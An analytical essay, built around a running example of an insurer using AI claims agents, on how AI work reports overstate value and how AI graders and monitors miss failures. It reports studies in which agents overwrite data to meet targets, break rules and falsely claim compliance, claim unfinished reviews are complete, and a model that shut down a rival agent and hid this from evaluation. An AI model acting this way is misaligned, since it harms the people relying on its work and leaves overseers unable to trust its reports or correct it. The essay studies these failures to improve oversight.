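An insurer may also never look at the information that would correct its beliefs. In Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014), a person notices a variable only if he already thinks it might matter. In the 2009 working version, a student meets professors mostly at work, where nobody is friendly, and other people more often at play, where everybody is. He never notices the setting, so he comes to expect 29 percent of professors and 62 percent of other people to be friendly, although occupation has no effect on friendliness.

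The insurer could make the same mistake with garages. Its managers assume that the choice of garage doesn't matter, so the claims database doesn't record it. The agents send 80 percent of damaged vans and 20 percent of damaged cars to a chain that charges 1,300 for a repair that costs 1,000 elsewhere. The average van repair then costs 1,240 and the average car repair 1,060. The insurer concludes that vans are expensive to fix and raises their premiums. From then on it expects to pay 1,240 for the average van repair, and it does, so it has no reason to ask about garages.

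Schwartzstein finds that a person whose attention wanders at random will eventually notice the missing variable. The time this takes depends on how hard it is to explain events without that variable, rather than on the size of the loss. A large loss with an ordinary explanation, such as expensive vans, may therefore go unnoticed for longer than a small loss that puzzles people.

High stakes don't guarantee attention either. Schwartzstein cites Michael Lewis's claim in *Moneyball* that professional baseball teams spent decades ignoring how often a batter reached base by a walk. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian seaweed farmers, many of them very experienced, who paid no attention to the size of the pods they planted even though it affected their yields. The farmers didn't change what they did when they had access to trial data,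 but they did after the researchers showed them summaries that pointed out the effect of pod size. The insurer could make a similar summary of repair costs by garage from its old invoices, but someone would first have to suspect the garages.

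## How do reports overstate what AI agents deliver?

In the running example, the monthly reports can overstate the agents' work by 20. This kind of error can arise in three ways, only one of which requires a false statement.

The report may leave out something the insurer values. Suppose it covers only claims closed and money paid out, and the agents' letters are correct but so hard to follow that some policyholders leave at the next renewal. Every figure in the report is right, but nobody counts those departures, so the agents look more valuable than they are.

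The agents may also improve the reported figures in ways that worsen outcomes the report leaves out. If the insurer trains its agents to close claims quickly, they may stop asking garages for invoices, because an invoice takes three days to arrive. The report would then show shorter closing times but not the rise in overpayments.

Or an agent may report something that never happened. It writes "invoice checked" in the case notes without having opened the invoice.

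An auditor who only confirmed the report's figures would catch the false case note but miss the other two losses. The insurer could correct for the bad letters by estimating once how many policyholders they drive away and deducting that. A deduction for the missing invoices would soon be out of date, because agents trained for speed keep finding new ways to work faster. And if the case notes are false, the insurer has no good data for calculating a deduction.

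### When pay depends on what can be measured

Economists first studied the problem of neglected tasks in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The employer can't see the effort and relies on measures of performance, which are noisy for some tasks and missing for others. It pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each thing it can measure.

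Suppose, for example, that a claims handler will happily work eight hours a day for a flat salary and doesn't care how the hours are divided. The insurer asks for four hours of settling claims and four of checking invoices. If the day's value is the hours of settling multiplied by the hours of checking, it comes to 4 × 4 = 16. The insurer then adds a bonus for each claim settled but has no measure of checking. An hour of checking now costs the handler an hour's bonuses, so the handler stops checking, stays late to settle more claims, and works ten hours that are worth 10 × 0 = 0. A smaller bonus would also stop the checking, since any bonus makes settling the better use of an hour.

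The best contract here is a flat salary, even if the insurer can count settled claims perfectly. The result is this extreme because the handler cares only about total hours and settling is worthless without checking. If unchecked settlements had some value, the best contract might still include a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom apply the idea to the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where the fear is that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also suggest separating easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into different jobs. The insurer could have one agent settle claims and another check invoices, and never score the invoice checker on speed.

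A flat salary has no exact equivalent for AI, because developers make agents useful by training them against some score. The closest equivalent is probably a general-purpose agent that the insurer instructs but does not train on its own performance figures.

### How far can the omitted value fall?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) leave out the worker's pay and dislike of effort and ask how bad the outcome can get. They describe the world by L attributes, such as speed and accuracy. The principal always prefers more of each, but resources are too limited to raise all of them forever. The agent gets a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world until that score is as high as possible.

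If this process converges, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the process would not yet have converged.

That minimum might still be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the principal ends up below any given level of value. First, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unwanted. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

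For the insurer, suppose the score covers only speed, and the agents can give up accuracy worth ℓ a month to gain speed worth 20ℓ / (10 + ℓ).

| Accuracy given up | Speed gained | Net change for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 | 18 | −72 |
| 990 | 19.8 | about −970 |

The gain in speed never reaches 20, but the agents can always get closer to it by giving up more accuracy. The insurer comes out ahead early on, which is unfortunate because a trial period would fall in this stage.

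The loss is unlimited because accuracy has no floor. If the agents could reduce accuracy by no more than 30, they would gain 15 in speed and leave the insurer 15 worse off, however hard they optimized. The theorem shows that nothing in the score itself stops the loss. It doesn't predict infinite losses for a real insurer, whose payment limits supply such a floor.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the score and that the agent never stops optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several proposals to limit how hard an AI system optimizes. An agent that stopped at the first row of the table would leave the insurer better off, but the insurer would have to know where to stop it.

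Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other solutions. The first is for the agent to leave everything outside the score unchanged, so that a higher score means more value. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The second is for the human to keep revising the score to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. If the agent might waste things, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once. This version of the model also assumes that the human sees the full state of the world before each revision, including the attributes that the score omits. An insurer that doesn't know its accuracy has fallen has no reason to add accuracy to the score, so revision helps much less with hidden losses than with those someone notices.

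### Agents under pressure to hit a target

So far the reported figures have all been true. Several recent experiments tested whether AI agents also falsify them.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 office-style tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 qualified, and another 25 had a lab value of 10.5, just over the cutoff of 10. An agent running on the model MiniMax M2.7 decided without evidence that these 25 values were probably data entry errors, and overwrote them all with values that passed.

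Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the target and one that only mentioned what reaching it would achieve. A panel of AI models scored the runs for deliberate violations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs. xAI's Grok 4.20 had them in 62.8 percent of runs, and nine of the 12 models had them in at least a quarter. Softer wording didn't reliably reduce violations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke rules in 45 percent of runs with the softer version and 42.5 percent with the version that demanded the target. When later asked to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations called at least 82 percent of them unethical.

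Li and colleagues describe this as a stress test that can't give failure rates for everyday use. No human checked the panel's scores. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested, but their comparison across generations gives little reason to count on improvement, since the rate rose in four product families and fell in five.

An insurer is more likely to tell its agents to finish the backlog than to set them a target for clinical trials. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the backlog instruction. They built seven fictional organizations, with staff directories, internal documents and chat, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. One such rule protected an insurance claim on hold for a fraud review. The agent could instead do most of the work honestly, stop, and report what remained.

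The 12 models, all with openly available weights, broke rules written in an internal document in 32.2 percent of runs. When the instructions told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and automatic messages sent it back to work whenever it stopped, the figure rose to 43.6 percent. The agents had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the agents broke it in only 8.5 percent of runs, even under pressure to finish. So an insurer can apparently prevent many violations by repeating its most important rules in the request, but it can only repeat the rules it thinks of.

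Lee and colleagues then compared 178 of the violations with the agents' final reports. In 60 cases the agent falsely reported that it had complied, and in two it didn't mention the matter. In another 49 it described what it had done without saying that this broke a rule, though an alert reader might notice. It disclosed the violation in the remaining 67. One agent sent an unapproved status update to 6,412 email subscribers and then listed the update as a draft awaiting approval.

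### Unfinished work reported as done

Agents also misreport their work when they have no target. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were short enough for a model to take in all at once, and nothing was broken or missing. The test leniently counted a file as read if the agent had been shown a single line unique to it.

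In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. It claimed the review was complete in 52.8 percent of these runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. The combined share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files to see whether the skipped reading mattered. Agents that read something from every file missed 32 percent of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 percent, but their users at least knew not to rely on them. When the researchers required agents to hand parts of the work to other agents, the agents read more files but were no more honest in reporting on reviews that stayed incomplete.

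Smyth and colleagues made these tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They suspect that training has rewarded the appearance of finished work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. If this explanation is right, false reporting itself results from optimizing a metric, because the graders in training scored the report instead of the work.

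Customer service is closer to claims handling. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which models from eight families handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. A program checked each result against the company's database and found 1,730 failures. In 45 percent of the airline failures and 47 percent of the retail ones, the agent told the customer the job was done. These false reports occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

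In telecom support the share was only 3 percent of failures. The simulated customer there could check the state of the system independently, while the airline and retail customers had to rely on what the agent told them. Advani thinks this may explain the difference but wants more examples before calling it a cause. This explanation would fit the insurer's complaints, which reveal underpaid claims but not overpaid ones.

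Agents also overstate their results in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for actual developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. They separately sorted 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. These 339 claims are only ones that users challenged, so we can learn little from them about the claims that users believed.

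The problem persists in newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for its November 2026 models, quotes an admission that these models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

The most important number for the insurer is h, the share of failures that its reports hide, which determines the ceiling of 35 / (1 − h). The experiments give a rough estimate of h that counts only failures the agent denied or left out.

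| Setting | Share of failures hidden | Ceiling on monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support (Advani) | 3% | 36 |
| Broken workplace rules (Lee and colleagues) | 35% | 54 |
| Airline support (Advani) | 45% | 64 |
| Incomplete file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 80% | 179 |

This calculation treats every failure as equally costly and assumes the insurer has only the agents' reports to go on, so the exact ceilings mean little. The spread between them is more informative, because a deduction based on one kind of work may be badly wrong for another. Li and colleagues found large differences even between near-identical tasks. The same models manipulated data in two-thirds of runs when preparing a journal submission and in fewer than one in 20 when applying to renew a grant.

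### Honest people can misjudge too

A report can also be wrong even when everyone involved is truthful. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut the time by about 20 percent.

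METR, which has since redesigned the experiment, thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, attributes the 2025 slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools. But the developers in the 2025 study were skilled people judging their own work, with no reason to flatter the AI, and they still believed it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If an insurer surveyed its remaining staff about how much the agents help, the answers would be honest but too unreliable to use in its accounts.

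### What does a count of output measure?

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can still overstate productivity gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code to its codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its AI system Claude wrote most of that code. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks this was somewhat high too.

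In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code implies about the value of a researcher's work. Code is only one part of the job, so the simplest version of the calculation uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine coding more than important coding.

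All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If Anthropic's line count is inflated by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about twofold. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks.

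Kwa's own best guess is a factor of about 2.5, and other people at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. That figure covers only the researchers' labor, but research also needs computing power. Under one formula that Kwa cites, increasing labor by a factor of 2.8 would speed up research overall by a factor of less than 1.8.

The gap between 8 and 2.5 comes almost entirely from what the count of lines of code leaves out. Nobody falsified the eightfold figure, and staff have little reason to inflate it, since Anthropic says it doesn't reward them for lines of code. If Anthropic did start paying by the line, Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests the gap would widen.

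Kwa's method infers the value of code partly from how much time researchers choose to spend on it, which works only if they spend their time sensibly. Kwa points out that they may write more code simply because it has become more fun. This weakness matters particularly for hidden losses, because if researchers overrate what AI does for them, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the estimate will also be too high.

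The slower alternative is to have people review the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this on its own jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models averaged 65 percent by the group's standards for human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

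*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round with newer models, in which none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, and two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

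Epoch's results are compatible with Anthropic's figures. Epoch tested models working alone on a few tasks, while Anthropic's engineers direct the models and review their output. Work that falls short of an employee's standard can also save that employee a lot of time.

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many standard benchmarks into one number. But when Hong graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower. An insurer using the index alone would have had little basis for choosing between them.

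## What can evaluations written by AI systems tell the principal?

Epoch AI could grade its models by hand because it had only a few tasks. An insurer that closes 10,000 claims a month would need a large staff to review them all, so it will be tempted to have a second AI model review them instead. This AI grader receives a closed file, the policy wording and instructions, for example to decide whether the payment was correct and explain why. The insurer then calculates a monthly error rate from the grader's verdicts.

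A grader's verdict is informative only if the grader approves good and bad work at different rates. Suppose the agents overpay 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, and the grader mistakenly objects to 5 percent of the correct payments. How much the principal learns from an approval then depends on how many of the overpayments the grader catches.

| Overpayments the grader catches | Overpaid share of the claims it approves |
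|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 36% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 10% |

The grader in the bottom row objects to good and bad payments equally often, so the insurer learns nothing from its approval, even if it explains its verdicts well.

A poor grader can still be useful if the insurer knows how poor it is. Suppose there are 1,000 overpayments and the grader catches 36 percent of them. Once people have removed the mistaken objections, the insurer is left with 360 overpayments and can divide by 0.36 to recover the total. But if it thinks the grader catches 90 percent, it will estimate only 400. The insurer therefore needs to know the catch rate, which it can't work out from the grades.

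The catch rate depends partly on how good the grader is at the task. Even a weak model can probably check the sums in a repair estimate, but deciding whether a neck injury is genuine may be as hard for the grader as it was for the agent.

What an evaluation can tell the principal also depends on what the grader can see. A grader that reads only the case notes will believe a false "invoice checked", and so would a careful person. Using a better model as the grader would not fix this, because the problem is in the evidence. The grader needs the invoice itself, preferably sent by the garage.

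### Reviewers who miss the same things

Two reviewers are better than one only to the extent that they miss different faults. Say that each misses a share p = 10 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss p², or 1 percent. Otherwise,

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. With ρ = 0.6, the share of faults that both reviewers miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, one reviewer misses 100. Adding the second reduces this to 64, whereas it would fall to 10 if their misses were independent.

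Adding more reviewers may help little. Their correlation would be 0.6 if, for example, they all gave the same verdict on a random 60 percent of faults and judged the rest independently. Ten reviewers would then still miss 6 percent of faults.

Shared mistakes do more damage when the grader shares them with the agent it is grading. Suppose the agent and the grader would each get 10 percent of claims wrong working alone, and the grader approves a wrong payment whenever it would have got that claim wrong itself. If their errors are independent, the grader approves 10 percent of the agent's mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the grader's own error rate is still 10 percent, but it approves 0.064 / 0.10 = 64 percent of the agent's mistakes and catches only 36 percent, as in the middle row of the table.

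If the insurer relies on these grades alone and every mistake costs the same, the share of the loss missing from its reports, h, rises from 0.10 to 0.64. The ceiling on the monthly loss, 35 / (1 − h), then rises from about 39 to 97.

Correlated reviewers also look more reliable. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults agree on 82 percent of them, because they both catch 81 percent and both miss 1 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they agree on 92.8 percent. An insurer that chose reviewers by how often they agreed would choose the correlated pair, which lets more faults through.

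### How alike are AI models?

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI models do share mistakes. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The measure subtracts it because two very accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right. For the correlated reviewers above, the formula gives (0.928 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.6. When two reviewers are equally accurate, the measure equals the correlation between their errors.

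Goel and colleagues modified error consistency in two ways to create CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts only matching answers. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question. If one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and another splits it 51 to 49, their top choices differ but their probabilities are nearly the same. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and a positive value means they agree more.

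They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields. The judges did not see the correct answers, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a much smaller Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model from Meta correct 67 percent of the time. But on the multiple-choice questions, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

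Accuracy explains some of that correlation, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge and also deserves a higher score. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The effect was greater for small judges. An insurer can't remove the bias just by buying its grader from a different company, though it can look for a grader that makes different mistakes.

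It may be getting harder to find AI evaluators whose mistakes differ from those of the models they evaluate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

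Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from injury claims. Still, the trend is awkward for the insurer. It will want to leave more of the grading to AI as the agents' mistakes get harder for people to find, and the graders may then be more likely to make the same mistakes.

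### Does a model favor its own work?

The grader most similar to an agent is another copy of the same model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tend to rate their own text above other text. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a model that writes better answers should rate them higher.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They used math, factual and programming questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model preferred its own answer even though the other one was better. Much of capable models' preference for their own answers was justified. Stronger models were more biased when their own answer was wrong, but they were wrong less often. Models also showed less of the harmful bias toward their own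 worse answers when they reasoned at length before judging.

A strong model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the overall error rate. But a copy of it used as a grader may be especially likely to approve the mistakes that remain, so the losses they cause can stay hidden. The insurer should measure how often its grader catches the agents' actual mistakes, because a general accuracy score mixes these with thousands of easy cases.

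### Graders with a stake in the result

An AI grader's verdicts can be biased even though the grader isn't paid. The company that sells it may also sell the agents, and would rather not have its grader report that they are overpaying a fifth of claims. Training can also bias a grader without anyone intending it. If the insurer keeps retraining its grader to avoid objections that the claims department disputes, the grader will learn to object less.

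Some models also manipulate evaluations when the setting gives them a reason. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news article, describes tests in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, shut down a competing agent. In some cases it hid its bad behavior from the evaluation or lowered another agent's rating. Anthropic had designed these tests to provoke bad behavior, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. An insurer that rewards its agents for their rank should still avoid letting them grade each other.

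### How Anthropic uses Claude to evaluate Claude

AI companies face a more severe version of the insurer's problem because they need to evaluate their own models. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it.

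Anthropic judged the risk small because it thinks models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the test results presumably came from software that the model had helped to repair. It is still some reason for confidence, because outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model.

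Both reasons concern deliberate tampering, but a model can also damage a test without hidden goals. If it misunderstands a question, it may answer wrongly and then change the scoring program to accept its answer, believing this is a fix. Anthropic gives a related warning that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

The errors Anthropic has since found in the published scores are small. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, an improved check for cheating flagged 11 cases in which a team of agents had reached the answer by an unintended route. After Anthropic blocked those routes and ran the 11 problems again, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. This correction covers only cheating that the improved check could recognize.

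A more serious omission took longer to discover. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests, after being given access to the open internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many, about 141,000. The agents missed one set, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

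So the company published the system card a month after the incident and learned of the incident six months after that. The incident doesn't refute the card, because Anthropic attributes all four break-ins to models that recklessly pursued their assigned task, not to a hidden goal of their own. But the searching agents failed before the step of judging behavior, so a better grader wouldn't have helped, because it would never have received the file.

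Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding known incidents is a sensible test of the search, but four are too few to make it a strong one. A search with an independent 30 percent chance of missing each incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents of a different kind.

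### Measuring how much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic also uses its models' ratings to estimate how much of its own research and development AI is doing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the estimate, along with figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records and used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

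The raters belong to the same family as the models whose contribution they rate. The 26 percent is too high if they tend to read "Claude and I fixed the training run" as a task that Claude led, and too low if researchers often leave Claude's part out of their messages. A constant error of a few points couldn't explain most of the rise since February. A change in how people write about their work could explain more of it, and people may well have started mentioning Claude more often as it became more useful. To check the ratings, people who know the projects could rate a random sample themselves.

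The figures on oversight show less human checking. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. One automated monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examined the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human. The people who read those 50 can judge whether the monitor's most urgent flags were correct, but they learn almost nothing about what it missed because they see only cases it flagged.

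### What did METR make of Anthropic's own assessment?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included a section in which Claude reviewed the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude has much in common with the models being assessed. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also reviewed the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

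Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

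For anyone planning ahead, the reservations matter more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, and METR doubts that present methods would show when that happens. The insurer could be in a similar position if its agents have done little damage only because they can't yet settle large claims on their own.

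Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR then reviewed a different part of the report more thoroughly, using a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

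### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such terms can matter. Certain industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when in fact 59 percent did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Faulty instruments would have scattered the readings on both sides of it, so the auditors were evidently writing down what their clients wanted.

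For two years, the researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning (back-checks), and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

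To copy the way Gujarat's auditors were assigned, an insurer can choose the grader itself instead of leaving the choice to the company that sells the agents. It could also assign each claim at random to one of several developers' graders. These steps address the conflict of interest but not the shared mistakes that Goel and colleagues found. Gujarat's auditors generally knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to report it. An AI grader may have no such reason and still miss an overpayment because it misreads the policy in the same way as the agent.

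The company that supplies the grader should also receive a fixed fee, so that it earns the same whether the grader approves 80 or 99 percent of claims. Training is the model's closest equivalent to pay, so nobody should train a grader on how satisfied the claims department was with its verdicts, for the same reason that plants shouldn't pay their own auditors.

Back-checks carry over best because they work whether the grader is incompetent, shares the agent's mistakes or has learned to please someone. Experienced adjusters would audit a random sample of graded claims, including ones the grader approved, without seeing the grades. This would give a direct estimate of the catch rate. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic similarly advised AI developers in November 2026 to validate AI graders against human experts and state how uncertain the results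 are.

Back-checks give a human auditor a reason to take care with all her measurements, because she knows that someone may repeat any of them. They would probably lose this effect with an AI grader, which may not respond to the prospect of a check at all. In that case, the insurer benefits from back-checks only if it corrects the grader's error rate or replaces the grader.

Training the grader on the back-checked claims is roughly equivalent to the bonus for accuracy. It should make the grader more accurate, but the grader will learn to predict the adjusters' verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the adjusters never flag a certain repair chain's prices, the grader will learn not to flag them either. The insurer would also need to keep some back-checked claims out of training, since a grader's score on claims it has already seen is a poor guide to how many new overpayments it will catch.

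## Can an organization still know what working without AI would be worth?

Even if the insurer could grade the agents' work perfectly, it would still need to know the value of its fallback to make the comparison. The 70 a month in its spreadsheet comes from the last year it had a full claims department. Suppose that was three years ago. Most of the handlers have since found other jobs, and the few experienced adjusters who stayed spend their days checking the agents' files.

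### Three values for one fallback

The value of 70 is what human claims handling was worth when the insurer last ran it. A rebuilt department might be worth more or less than that today, and the insurer would get much less while rebuilding it.

Suppose a rebuilt department would yield 60 a month, because wages have risen and the best handlers aren't coming back. (It could also yield more than 70, if ordinary claims software has improved.) Rebuilding takes 12 months, during which a half-staffed office of trainees yields 20 a month. The insurer also pays the usual 300 for recruiting, training and setting up, and it plans 60 months ahead. Going back would then bring an average of

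(12 × 20 + 48 × 60 − 300) / 60 = 47 a month.

| Value used for the fallback | Per month | After the switching cost | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When last run | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| After rebuilding | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| During rebuilding | 20 | 15 | 85 |
| Average over all 60 months | 52 | 47 | 53 |

The bottom row is the right one for this decision. An insurer that still used the figure of 70 would leave over a loss of 40, although staying would bring it 60 a month and leaving only 47. It could easily make the opposite mistake partway through a return to human handlers. After six months, the board would have seen results of only 20 a month. If it took those for the handlers' normal output, it might bring back agents that were costing it 70.

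A fully informed insurer in this position should accept a loss of 50, which it should have refused three years earlier, so the rise in the tolerated loss from 35 to 53 is not itself an error. The fallback bound still holds, but it now allows larger losses. If the planners also undervalue the fallback, that error raises the tolerated loss further.

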